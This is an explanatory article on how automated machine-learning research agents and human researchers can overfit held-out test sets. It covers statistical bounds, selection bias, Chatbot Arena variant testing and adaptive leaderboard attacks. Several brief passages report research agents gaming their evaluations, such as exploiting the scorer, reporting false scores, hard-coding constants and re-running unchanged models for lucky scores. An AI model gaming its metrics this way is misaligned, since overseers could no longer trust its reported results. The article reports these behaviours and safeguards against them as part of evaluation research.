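# Overfitting of held-out test sets by automated machine-learning research

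## What a held-out set guarantees and why automation might break it

Machine learning fits a program, called a model, to examples instead of having someone write its rules. A model can score well on those examples by memorizing them, so practitioners test it on data they have set aside, called a held-out set. The practice goes back to about 1960, when Woody Bledsoe took characters handwritten by 50 people, tuned his recognition method on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten. The method got roughly 60% of the characters wrong. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) suggests that this may have been the first such split.

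Many projects now divide their data into three sets. The model learns from the training set. To guide the search, researchers score many candidates (each a model, method or configuration) on the validation set and continue from the better ones. The test set is for the final measurement. Validation and test sets are both called held-out sets, and a test set can easily become a validation set. This happens once researchers use their scores on a public test set to plan the next experiment.

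A held-out score is useful only as an estimate of population performance, the score a candidate would get on unlimited fresh data from the same source. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, write population performance as V(A) = E[s(A, W)], where s(A, W) is the score of system A, between 0 and 1, on one randomly drawn task W. Nobody can observe V directly. The generalization gap is the difference between a candidate's score on the data used to choose it and its score on fresh data. A search overfits a held-out set when it creates this gap.

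Only people used to run these searches. Now research agents, which are AI systems that propose, run and score machine-learning experiments with little human help, run them too. Each score an agent requests is another query to the held-out set. Whether these queries make its scores less reliable faster than human use did depends on what the set guaranteed to begin with.

### The error in one score, and in many

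Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of items. If a candidate gets a share p of n items right, the standard error of that accuracy, its typical distance from population performance, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score of 90% on 10,000 items, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 89.4% to 90.6%. The coding benchmark HumanEval has only 164 items, so a score of 90% on it would have a standard error of 2.3 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. The formula assumes that the items are independent, which is false when several questions are about the same reading passage. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that accounting for this dependence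 made the standard error about three times as large.

A standard error describes what typically happens. For a guarantee, statisticians use Hoeffding's inequality. Take one candidate, fixed before anyone looks at the held-out set, with item scores between 0 and 1. Then

P(|held-out score − population performance| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). With 10,000 items and δ = 0.05, ε is 1.4 points. This margin is wider than the interval above because it holds for any distribution of scores and any sample size, without a normal approximation.

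Now take k candidates, all fixed in advance. The chance that at least one of the k estimates misses by more than ε is no greater than the sum of the separate chances. This is the union bound, and it multiplies the right-hand side by k. Solving again gives

ε = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)).

The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates, k, because it depends on k only through a logarithm. On the same 10,000 items, it grows from 1.4 points for one candidate to 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. If nothing else affected the margin, agents running a few thousand experiments would not be a concern.

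The guarantee applies only to candidates fixed in advance. Suppose a researcher tries two learning rates, sees the second score higher, and builds a third candidate on it. Part of the second's advantage may come from peculiarities of these 10,000 items, and the third candidate inherits that advantage. Its design now depends on the items used to evaluate it. Shirali (2022) explains in *Sequential Nature of Recommender Systems Disrupts the Evaluation Process* that such a candidate is a function of the whole test set, so its losses on separate items are no longer independent and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. A search is called adaptive when later candidates depend on feedback about earlier ones.

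Nearly all real searches are adaptive. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) notes that correcting for many tests is easy when the list of hypotheses is known and independent of the held-out set. Its examples of adaptive reuse include tuning a model's settings, selecting its input features and deciding when to stop training. Textbooks have warned about this for half a century. Richard Duda and Peter Hart called it "training on the testing data" in 1973, and Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman advise keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. The essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out that machine-learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet for anyone to use.

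An adaptively chosen candidate may still have an accurate score, but the theorem no longer gives any reason to think so.

### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released a compact example of automated research. As Karpathy (2026) describes it in *autoresearch*, the loop runs like this:

1. A person writes instructions in a text file and starts an AI coding agent.
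2. The agent edits one file, which contains a small language model, its optimizer (the routine that adjusts the model's parameters) and the training code. It may change anything there. A separate file holds the data preparation and the evaluation code, and the agent has to leave that one alone.
3. The edited script trains the model for exactly five minutes on a single graphics processor.
4. The evaluation code computes validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of held-out text. Lower is better, and the measure does not depend on the model's vocabulary size, so quite different designs remain comparable.
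5. If the number beats the best so far, the agent keeps the change and works from there. If not, it reverts the file. Then it proposes another edit.

That makes about 12 experiments an hour. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that Karpathy's own agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. Critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of automated search methods that mostly use random variation or evolutionary algorithms to pick the next change. Karpathy answered that a language model writes arbitrary code, learns from its earlier experiments and can search the internet. He also expects the approach to spread, saying that any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate "can be autoresearched by an agent swarm".

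Every five-minute run is a query to the same validation text. The search adapts to that text because each accepted edit becomes the base for the next one, and because the agent also learns from the scores of edits it rejected. The loop never evaluates the final model on a separate test set. According to *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), people who have scaled up the loop describe its central vulnerability as Goodhart risk on the validation metric. The term comes from Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

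### Five reasons a score may fall on new data

Suppose an agent's best model scores 92% on the validation set and 89% on other data. This gap, which people tend to call overfitting, has at least five possible causes, and they require different remedies.

The agent may simply have been lucky. Every score contains some noise, so the highest of many scores tends to be one that noise has pushed up. This effect, called lucky selection or the winner's curse, requires no feedback. It would occur even among a thousand copies of one method that differed only in their random seeds.

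When this assumption is broken, the search can adapt to the sample, accumulating choices over many rounds that suit these particular items rather than the population. Sun and colleagues distinguish this adaptation from luck by considering what would happen if every round used fresh evaluation data. Picking the best of several candidates and testing repeatedly would still produce errors, but there would be no adaptive dependence, because that comes from reusing the same data.

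A model's score can drop on a new test set because the data distribution differs, even if the search did not overfit the original test set. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures, every model lost accuracy, but models that did better on the old set also did better on the new one. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* attributes the drop to poor transfer between two similar datasets, because later models kept their lead on the new sets even though their developers had more time to adapt to the old ones.

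Test items may also have been in the training data. Language models learn from huge crawls of the web, and evaluators usually cannot tell what those crawls contained. A model that has trained on the test questions gets an inflated score even the first time it is evaluated on them.

Last, the scorer may be faulty, or the agent may have exploited it. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), code that agents cannot edit measures all the scores, so no agent can report a false score or running time. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, which set two agents to work on recordings of Quran recitation, also inspects the final programs for hard-coded constants and for lookups tied to individual recordings. Faults can also occur without bad behavior by the agent. A practitioner writing for O'Reilly ran autoresearch overnight and later found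 that a linter, a tool that tidies code automatically, had changed a learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 every time the agent saved its file. The scores were genuine, but they came from a different method than the one in the agent's log.

| Cause of the drop | Does it require feedback from earlier scores? | Does fresh data from the same source reveal it? | Does a larger held-out set reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
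| Lucky selection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptation to the sample | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Different data distribution | No | No, the score holds up there | No |
| Test items seen in training | No | Yes, if the model has never met the fresh items | Not if the extra items were public too |
| Faulty or exploited scorer | No, though feedback helps an agent find the flaw | Only with a sound scorer | No |

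In the table, luck and adaptation differ only in that adaptation needs feedback. Researchers can separate their effects by measuring how much larger the gap is for an adaptive search than for a search of the same size whose candidates ignore all earlier scores.

### The argument that agents will wear out held-out sets

The worry about research agents puts the statistics together with the speed of loops like Karpathy's:

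1. Research agents make far more queries to a held-out set than people do.
2. Reuse does more damage as the number of queries grows.
3. Whatever protected human benchmarks under heavy reuse may not protect them against agents.
4. So agents will wear out held-out sets faster than people did.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and reports surprisingly little evidence of serious overfitting from test-set reuse. Query counts alone don't explain why so many human queries led to so little apparent overfitting, so the argument includes a premise about protection.

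The claim that agents overfit test sets faster can mean two things. The weaker claim is that agents behave as people do but work faster, so a test set that lasted ten years might last some months, though each query would do no more harm than before. The stronger claim is that an agent's query does more harm than a person's, and only the premise about missing protection supports it.

Whether agents query held-out data more than people do depends on whether they are compared with one researcher or with a whole field. Karpathy's single agent averaged 350 experiments a day. The Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, drew 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams over nearly three years, or about 40 a day. The agent is much faster than one researcher, but it is not obviously ahead of everyone who has ever scored a model on ImageNet. An agent's queries to a private validation set also make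 only that set less reliable, and don't affect the public benchmark.

The most important question about repeated queries to a held-out set is how fast the error grows with their number. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives two theoretical rates for k candidates and n test items: error of order √(log(k)/n) when the candidates are chosen independently of the test data, and as much as √(k/n) for a simple adaptive strategy. With 10,000 items, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 widens the union bound from 1.7 points to 2.3, but multiplies the error by ten at the adaptive worst-case rate. Tracking the generalization gap after each query, on a further sample that the search never uses, would give evidence of where real searches fall between the two rates.

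The claim about protection is harder to test, because researchers first have to establish what the protection was. One proposal is that people's models resemble each other and make similar mistakes. Another is that researchers only publish clear improvements over the previous best. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, examine a third, that successful methods are simple enough to describe in very few words. For each proposal, the relevant evidence is whether agents' candidates have the same property. They might not, because Autoresearch keeps any change that lowers the metric, however slightly, and its agent can write any code. But a language model learned machine learning largely from human papers and code, so it may well use the same architectures and optimizers that people do.

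This conclusion can be tested directly by letting agents search against a validation set, then scoring the changes they kept on untouched data from the same source. The test would show how far the two scores differ and whether the accepted changes also improve performance on the population, and these results need not agree. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* observes that model rankings have carried over from one dataset to another far better than absolute scores. If every candidate's validation score is two points too high, an agent can still pick the best candidate. Even a small gap is a problem if the validation set leads the agent to accept changes that don't help on the population, because the agent relies on it to decide which changes to keep.

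## Selection bias in the best of many noisy runs

The size of the winner's curse depends on the number of candidates and the noise in their scores. Suppose an agent trains k candidates that all have the same population performance μ. Candidate i scores sᵢ = μ + eᵢ, where the errors eᵢ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each score is unbiased on its own, but the highest score is the one with the largest error.

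### How far the top score exceeds the truth

Write M for the largest of the k errors. For any t > 0,

exp(t·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)] ≤ k·exp(t²σ²/2).

The left inequality is Jensen's, which applies because the exponential function is convex. The right one holds because the largest of k positive numbers is at most their sum, and each exp(teᵢ) has mean exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ ln(k)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln k)/σ, so

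E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln k).

The bound is a little high for realistic numbers of candidates. With k = 1,000 it gives 3.72σ, while the exact expected maximum, computed numerically, is 3.24σ.

If 1,000 candidates all have a true accuracy of 90% and are scored on 10,000 items, the standard error σ of each score is 0.3 points, and the best score will be about 0.97 points too high, or roughly 91%. With ten candidates the excess would be 0.46 points, and with a million it would be 1.46. The number of items matters much more than the number of candidates. On a test set of 500 items, σ is 1.34 points, and the best of the same 1,000 candidates would look about 4.3 points better than it is. The excess is smaller when candidates make the same mistakes, because their scores are correlated.

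An ordinary confidence interval around the winning score doesn't correct for selection bias. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated 50 equally good candidates on 500 items. The top score was 4.29 points too high on average, and a nominal 95% interval around it contained the true score only 49.3% of the time. Every interval that missed was centered too high and lay entirely above the true score. The intervals were wider than they needed to be, since the reported standard error was 1.58 times the real spread of the winning score.

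### When the top scorer is still the right choice

Real candidates differ in quality. Suppose their population performances qᵢ are normally distributed around an average μ with variance τ², and sᵢ = qᵢ + eᵢ as before. The scores then have variance τ² + σ², and the covariance between a candidate's score and its true quality is τ². The best prediction of quality from the score is therefore

E[qᵢ | sᵢ] = μ + (τ²/(τ² + σ²))·(sᵢ − μ).

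The fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²), called the shrinkage factor, is the share of a candidate's lead over the average that should remain on fresh data. An agent can estimate it from its own log by subtracting σ² from the variance of the scores to get τ².

For 1,000 candidates and σ = 0.3 points, the best score breaks down like this:

| True spread τ (points) | Shrinkage factor | Top score's lead over the average | Real part | Luck |
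|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.02 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 1.37 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 2.17 | 1.74 | 0.43 |

The shrinkage factor is the same for every candidate, so shrinking the scores doesn't change their order. The top scorer therefore also has the highest expected quality, so choosing it is correct even though its score is inflated. When the candidates barely differ in quality, though, choosing it gains almost nothing.

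This no longer holds if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose μ is 90% and τ is two points. A candidate that scores 95% on 100 items has a σ of 3 points, so its estimate shrinks to about 91.5%. One that scores 94% on 10,000 items shrinks only to about 93.9%, which makes it the better choice. An agent that tests some ideas on a small subset and others on the full set should not compare the raw scores.

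### Noise from test items and noise from seeds

So far σ has stood for all the noise in a score, but it has at least two sources. One is the finite test set, which may happen to contain items that suit a candidate. The other is the random seed, which sets the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data, so that two runs of identical code give different models. If an agent runs a candidate with r seeds and averages the scores, the variance of the average is

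σ²(items) + σ²(seed)/r.

With 0.3 points of item noise and 0.4 of seed noise, a single run has a total noise of 0.5 points. Averaging sixteen runs reduces the total to 0.32, but no number of runs can bring it below 0.3, because every run uses the same items. Only more items, or fresh ones, can reduce the item noise.

Randomly sampling a language model's answers adds noise to its scores, as training does. Zhang and colleagues turned on random sampling and had one model answer 1,001 law questions ten times under each of five configurations. In 11.6% of the question-configuration pairs, the answer was right on some attempts and wrong on others. Averaging scores over several attempts reduces this noise too.

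Picking the best seed is a common way to use seed noise to raise a score, and some research agents have re-run an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. If a researcher reports the best of five seeds for a new method and a single seed for the old one, the new method gets an expected advantage of 1.16 seed standard deviations, or 0.47 points in the example above. Some seeds do produce better models, so part of that advantage may be real for the selected model, and deploying it is fine. But the advantage is not evidence that the method is better, and the next person to run the method should expect an average seed.

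### Lucky incumbents in keep-if-better loops

In Karpathy's loop, each new run must beat the lowest of many noisy validation scores, and the loop never measures that score again. Bertran and colleagues write out a similar rule.

Suppose none of the agent's edits makes any difference. The kth candidate then has a 1/k chance of beating all the earlier ones, since each of the k is equally likely to be the best. Over 1,000 runs, the loop would accept about 6.5 worthless edits on average (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), half of them in the first 40 runs. Over 700 runs, the length of Karpathy's search, it would accept about six. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain all 20 of the improvements his agent found, though it could explain some.

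The loop also makes the opposite mistake of rejecting real improvements. Suppose the incumbent has a true accuracy of 90% but a stored score of 91%, because it was the luckiest of many runs. A new candidate with a true accuracy of 90.5% and 0.3 points of independent noise would beat that stored score only about 5% of the time, but it would beat the incumbent's true accuracy about 95% of the time. A long run of rejections late in a search therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has run out of good ideas. Re-running the incumbent alongside each serious challenger removes the luck due to its seed, but removing the luck due to the test items requires new items.

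Those percentages treat the two scores as independent. Two candidates scored on the same items usually get most of the same items right, and then only the items on which they disagree add noise to the comparison. If the challenger alone is right on a share b of n items and the incumbent alone on a share c, the difference in accuracy is b − c and its standard error is

√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n).

Suppose that, on a set of 10,000 items, only the challenger is right on 2.25% and only the incumbent is right on 1.75%, so the challenger leads by half a point. The standard error of this paired difference is 0.20 points. If each candidate had been tested on its own 10,000 items, the standard error would have been 0.42 points, and matching the paired comparison would have taken more than four times as many items. A loop with a fixed validation set gets this reduction automatically, but the agent has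 to save the result on each item, not just the total, to know how much noise is left. Pairing also doesn't cancel the winner's curse, since the largest of many paired differences is still likely to overestimate the true difference.

### What selection has cost in ordinary tuning

Researchers documented this problem well before research agents existed. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples each from a known distribution. On each dataset, they tuned a classifier's hyperparameters, the settings that training does not fit. They did this using cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn. The cross-validation error fell steadily throughout tuning, but the true error fell for only about 30 to 40 steps before it began to rise.

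Cawley and Talbot found the same pattern on real data. One version of their classifier had one scale setting for all input features, and a more flexible version had a separate setting for each. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could not do worse. On a heart-disease dataset, it got a better selection score (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but a higher test error (22.8% against 16.7%). It was significantly better on only one of 13 datasets. Cawley and Talbot concluded that low variance in a selection score matters at least as much as low bias. A constant bias raises every candidate's score equally, so it doesn't change which one wins, but noise can. However, their tuning procedure adjusted the settings step by step to lower the selection score, so the result combines luck with adaptation.

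Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, come closer to measuring luck alone. They reanalyzed seven large collections of published tuning runs that used random or grid search, so earlier scores had no influence on later candidates. At each point in a search, the incumbent is the configuration with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the current incumbent's test error minus the lowest test error of any incumbent so far. Relative overtuning divides this by the largest improvement in test error of any incumbent over the first configuration. If test error falls from 20% for the first configuration to 15% for a later incumbent, then rises to 16% for the final one, overtuning is one percentage point and relative overtuning is 0.2, meaning that a fifth of the largest improvement was lost. Relative overtuning above 1 means that the final choice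 is worse than the first configuration.

About 60% of runs had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their gain. In about 10%, the search ended with a worse configuration than it started with. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved test performance by less than 0.001 (on a scale where accuracy runs from 0 to 1), because they had hardly any gain to lose. Overtuning also varied widely between collections. One had almost none, while in two others more than half the runs overtuned and more than 15% did so severely.

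One of the collections systematically varied the conditions of 14,400 random searches, each covering 500 configurations. Longer searches were more likely to overtune, but the effect leveled off. Using 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning by about half. Repeated cross-validation lowered the odds by almost 40% compared with a single validation split. Flexible models overtuned far more often than a simple linear one. Schneider and colleagues also compared random search with two Bayesian optimizers, which use earlier scores to pick the next configuration. The optimizers overtuned slightly more often, but when they did, the amount of overtuning was about a quarter smaller.

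Overtuning and the generalization gap are different quantities and can move in opposite directions. Some searches drew a new split into training and validation data for each configuration. When these searches used a single validation split per configuration and scored models by how well they ranked positive examples above negative ones, the new splits made the gap larger but made overtuning rarer and led to better final choices. An inflated score therefore does not show that the search chose badly. Selection usually did little damage in these data, and did the most where validation data were scarce.

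### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

A public leaderboard has the same problem if companies can test many models and publish one. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model uses the votes to rate each language model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had tested many private variants at once and could choose which to release. Meta tested 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10.

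Singh and colleagues argued that publishing the best of N variants inflates its rating, and simulated the effect for a family of variants with an average rating of 1,200. The paper gives two inconsistent results, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and a gain of about 50 points from 20. In a real experiment, they submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

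LMArena, which operates the arena, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two copies' confidence intervals overlap, and that the size of the simulated gain depends entirely on a variance the researchers chose. In LMArena's own simulation, the best of 50 identical submissions scored about 11 points too high after 3,000 votes. An accompanying technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, gives the bias as proportional to √(log M/n) for M variants and n votes, which again follows the expected-maximum formula. The note objects that the disputed simulation mixes real differences between variants with noise, and argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

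Singh and colleagues' simulation includes τ, while the operators' includes only σ. The operators are right that a gain from τ is not a statistical error, but it is a gain in winning arena votes and may not carry over to other uses. It is also unfair to a company that can submit only one variant. The intervals on the identical copies were about 21 points either side, which implies a σ of about 11. A 17-point difference between two such scores is unremarkable, but with that much noise, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high. The operators' figure of 11 points for 50 variants implies a σ of about 5, which would take roughly five times as many votes. Most of the disagreement about noise is therefore explained by how many votes each variant had received.

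Fresh votes after release correct the bias, as LMArena says, but slowly if the old votes still count. Adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce an 11-point excess to about 6.6 points. For companies that had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena promised to label the score provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still allows companies to test several variants privately, and treats a score from such testing as preliminary until the released model has "enough fresh votes".

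### Scoring a frozen shortlist on fresh items

The simplest way to get an honest score for a winner is to choose it on one set of items and score it on another. This wastes data, and the result depends on how the items happened to fall. Zhang and colleagues propose a method called SIREN that uses many splits:

1. The search ends, and the researcher freezes a shortlist of the candidates it produced, such as ten prompts for the same model.
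2. The researcher takes a pool of items that the search never used and splits it at random into two halves.
3. The scores on one half determine a weight for each candidate, with higher scorers getting more.
4. The other half supplies the scores that go into a weighted average.
5. The researcher repeats this with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and averages the results.

A bootstrap then provides a confidence interval without re-running the search. It repeatedly gives the items random weights and approximately recomputes the estimate, which accounts for the fact that each item can affect both the weights and the final scores. In the simulation with 50 equal candidates, SIREN's interval contained the true value 94.4% of the time, compared with 49.3% for the ordinary interval.

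Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the math and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The 176 combinations covered both subjects, eleven open-weight models, two methods of searching for prompts and four search budgets. Their reference was the value of SIREN's own weighting rule over 100,000 random splits. On math questions with random search, the top score averaged 3.06 points above the reference, while SIREN was within 0.01 points of it. The top score matched the reference on whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in only 21 of 44 cases, and SIREN matched it in 42. With DSPy, a library that optimizes prompts, the top score was 1.43 points above the reference.

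These gaps can reflect real differences between candidates as well as the winner's curse. SIREN weights each candidate in proportion to the exponential of its score, which lies between 0 and 1, so a candidate that leads another by five points gets only about 5% more weight. The reference is therefore close to the average of the whole shortlist, and a top candidate that really is better will also exceed it. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the expected performance of its own choice, the plain top score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24. Both were right about the default prompt in 165 of 176 cases. This comparison probably understates the luck in the top score, because it treats the observed items as the whole population.

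SIREN would fit the end of an agent's run, when the agent can freeze its last few accepted versions and score them on items it has never queried. It can't correct the scores that guided the search earlier. Its guarantee also applies only to the frozen shortlist, not to one that another run of the same search might have produced. Zhang and colleagues examined this by running one search ten times, with two seeds on each of five development samples. The value of the weighting rule in one run was 0.47 points below the average performance of the winners across runs. The 95% interval for that difference was −2.98 to +1.89 points, too wide to show that the two agree to within a point.

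## How adaptive feedback makes overfitting worse

Lucky selection inflates a score by the largest of many chance errors. A search that builds new candidates from old scores can also add up many small errors, and their sum grows much faster than their maximum. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives an example in which the competitor never trains a model or looks at the data.

### A majority vote of random guesses

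Suppose a test set has n items, each labeled 0 or 1, and the organizer keeps the labels secret. A competitor does the following:

1. Generate k random labelings, each of which gives every item a 0 or a 1 by coin toss.
2. Submit each labeling and record its score, the share of items it gets right.
3. Reverse every labeling that scored below half, changing each 0 to 1 and each 1 to 0. A labeling that was right on 49.6% of the items is now right on 50.4%.
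4. Give each item the label that most of the k labelings now assign to it, and submit the result.

In Blum and Hardt's version, the competitor throws away the low scorers. Reversing them gives the same result with half as many queries.

The score of a random labeling has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or half a point for 10,000 items. After the reversals, the average labeling scores 1/√(2πn) above one half, or 0.4 points. Each labeling is therefore right on any given item with probability 1/2 + 1/√(2πn), independently of the others. The expected number of correct votes on that item exceeds k/2 by k/√(2πn), and its standard deviation is about √k/2. Dividing the excess by the standard deviation gives √(2k/(πn)), so the majority is right with a probability of about

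Φ(√(2k/(πn))),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. This is also the expected score of the final submission. For 10,000 items, it compares with plain selection as follows:

| Random labelings submitted | Best single labeling | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| 400 | 51.5% | 56.3% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% |

The true accuracy is 50% in every cell, because the coin tosses contain no information about the labels of new items. Blum and Hardt simulated the method on 12,000 random labels and used 4,000 of them to compute the leaderboard score. The final submission scored well above chance on those 4,000 and stayed near 50% on the other 8,000. The competitor didn't need to know which labels were used. Rounding scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle did, didn't prevent this, because the method only needs scores accurate to within about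 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points here.

Only the final submission is adaptive, meaning that it depends on earlier scores. The competitor can fix all k labelings before seeing any score, so the union bound applies to them. With 400 labelings and 10,000 items, there is a 95% chance that all 400 scores are within 2.2 points of their true values, but the final submission's score is 6.3 points too high.

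### Two growth rates

Picking the best of k candidates inflates a score only at the rate √(log(k)/n). The majority vote inflates it at the rate √(k/n), because the k small advantages add up in proportion to k while the random variation in the vote grows only as √k, so their ratio grows as √k. When k is much smaller than n, the inflation from the vote is close to (1/π)√(k/n).

The majority vote needs about 250 queries to inflate a score on 10,000 items by five points, whereas picking the best of many random labelings would take more than 10²¹ queries.

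Seeing exact scores can't make a search overfit much faster than the majority vote's rate of √(k/n). *Patterns, predictions, and actions* proves this by representing the search as a tree. A score on n items can take only n + 1 values, so a search with fixed rules has at most n + 1 ways to continue after each query, and at most (n + 1)^k possible histories after k queries. The rules determine the whole tree before anyone draws the held-out set, so the union bound applies to every candidate in it. Replacing k with (n + 1)^k in the union bound gives a margin of order √(k log(n)/n), which is larger than √(k/n) only by a logarithmic factor.

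### How much information the scores reveal

The same argument works for other kinds of feedback. If b bits are enough to write down everything a search has learned from the held-out set, the search has at most 2^b possible final candidates. Dwork and colleagues point out that a union bound over these possibilities multiplies the failure probability by at most 2^b, whatever the data distribution. With Hoeffding's inequality, the margin becomes

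ε = √((b ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/(2n)).

Only information from the held-out set counts toward b. An agent can use any amount of training data, background knowledge and computation without widening the margin.

Suppose an agent queries a test set of 10,000 items 400 times. If each query returns an exact score, the agent gets up to 13.3 bits per query, and the margin for the final candidate is 43 points. If the agent learns only whether each candidate beat a threshold, it gets one bit per query, and the margin falls to 11.9 points. If at most 20 of those answers are "yes", the whole history fits in about 111 bits, and the margin falls to 6.4 points.

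Hiding the digits of the score would not stop the majority vote, because it uses only whether each labeling scored above half, which is one bit per query. The vote inflates the score by 6.3 points, about half of the margin for 400 bits.

A competitor who sees exact scores and knows which items are in the test set can work out every label and submit a perfect labeling, whereas a majority vote of 10,000 labelings reaches only 79%. Identifying 10,000 unknown labels takes at least 750 exact scores, since each score provides at most 13.3 bits of information. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in 1963 that on the order of n/log n queries are enough to identify n labels, as Feldman, Frostig and Hardt recount in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). If the organizer reported which items each submission got right, a single query would reveal every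 label of a two-class test set. An agent that reads item-by-item error logs can therefore overfit with far fewer queries than one that sees only an average score.

Counting bits overstates the danger when answers are noisy, because a long answer may contain little information about the data. For such cases, Dwork and colleagues define max-information, the logarithm of the largest factor by which an answer can raise the probability of any dataset. If max-information is m bits, an error that would have probability β on independent data has probability at most 2^m·β. The measure applies to both short answers and answers protected by differential privacy, which adds enough noise to hide the effect of any one item. Thresholdout, their method for reusing a held-out set, relies on this kind of noise.

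### The limit of about n² queries

The theory of adaptive search usually deals with statistical queries, in which an analyst names a yes-or-no property and asks what share of the population has it. A classifier's accuracy is one such share. An algorithm answers the queries using n samples and must keep every answer within a fixed tolerance of the population value.

Answering each query with its exact average on a sample of n data points can fail after a number of queries proportional to n. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that an analyst can use that many queries, all fixed in advance, to reconstruct nearly the whole dataset, then ask one more whose sample average is misleading. They also show that adding independent noise to each answer raises the number of safe queries to roughly n².

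In general, no practical algorithm can do much better than the noisy method. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no computationally efficient algorithm can accurately answer slightly more than n³ adaptively chosen queries. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to order n², which matches what the noisy method achieves, up to logarithmic factors.

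Both proofs use fingerprinting codes, which computer scientists invented to trace pirated films and software to the buyers who leaked them. The analyst's queries serve as the watermarks, and the accurate answers eventually reveal that a particular item is in the sample. The analyst then leaves that item out of later queries and looks for the next. Hardt and Ullman's analyst needs about n² queries for each item, or about n³ in total. Steinke and Ullman's code identifies items as the queries proceed and needs only on the order of n² queries in total. Once the analyst knows nearly the whole sample, they can easily find a query on which the sample misrepresents the population.

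The results assume, as much of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but hard to invert, and the analyst needs them to encrypt each query so that the answering algorithm can read it only at its own sample points. The data must also have many dimensions, because with few possible data points a large sample would match the population on every query. If the number of dimensions is of order n², Steinke and Ullman's limit holds without the cryptographic assumption, even for algorithms with unlimited computing power. With fewer dimensions, very slow algorithms can answer exponentially many queries.

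It is more questionable to assume that the analyst knows the population distribution and the answering algorithm does not, since someone who knew the population would not need a test set. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) removes this advantage by separating the party that chooses the distribution from the one that asks the queries. On the order of n² accurate answers are still enough to reconstruct most of the sample if the algorithm uses only each query's values on its own sample. Ordinary leaderboards score this way, so removing the analyst's advantage does little to protect them.

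Randomness also affects how many adaptive queries an algorithm can answer accurately. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any deterministic algorithm err by more than 0.1 within order n log n queries. The analyst lists every dataset consistent with the answers so far, then picks a query for which any accurate answer rules out a fixed fraction of them. Against analysts with realistic computing power, a deterministic algorithm can still answer about n² queries accurately by using pseudorandom noise.

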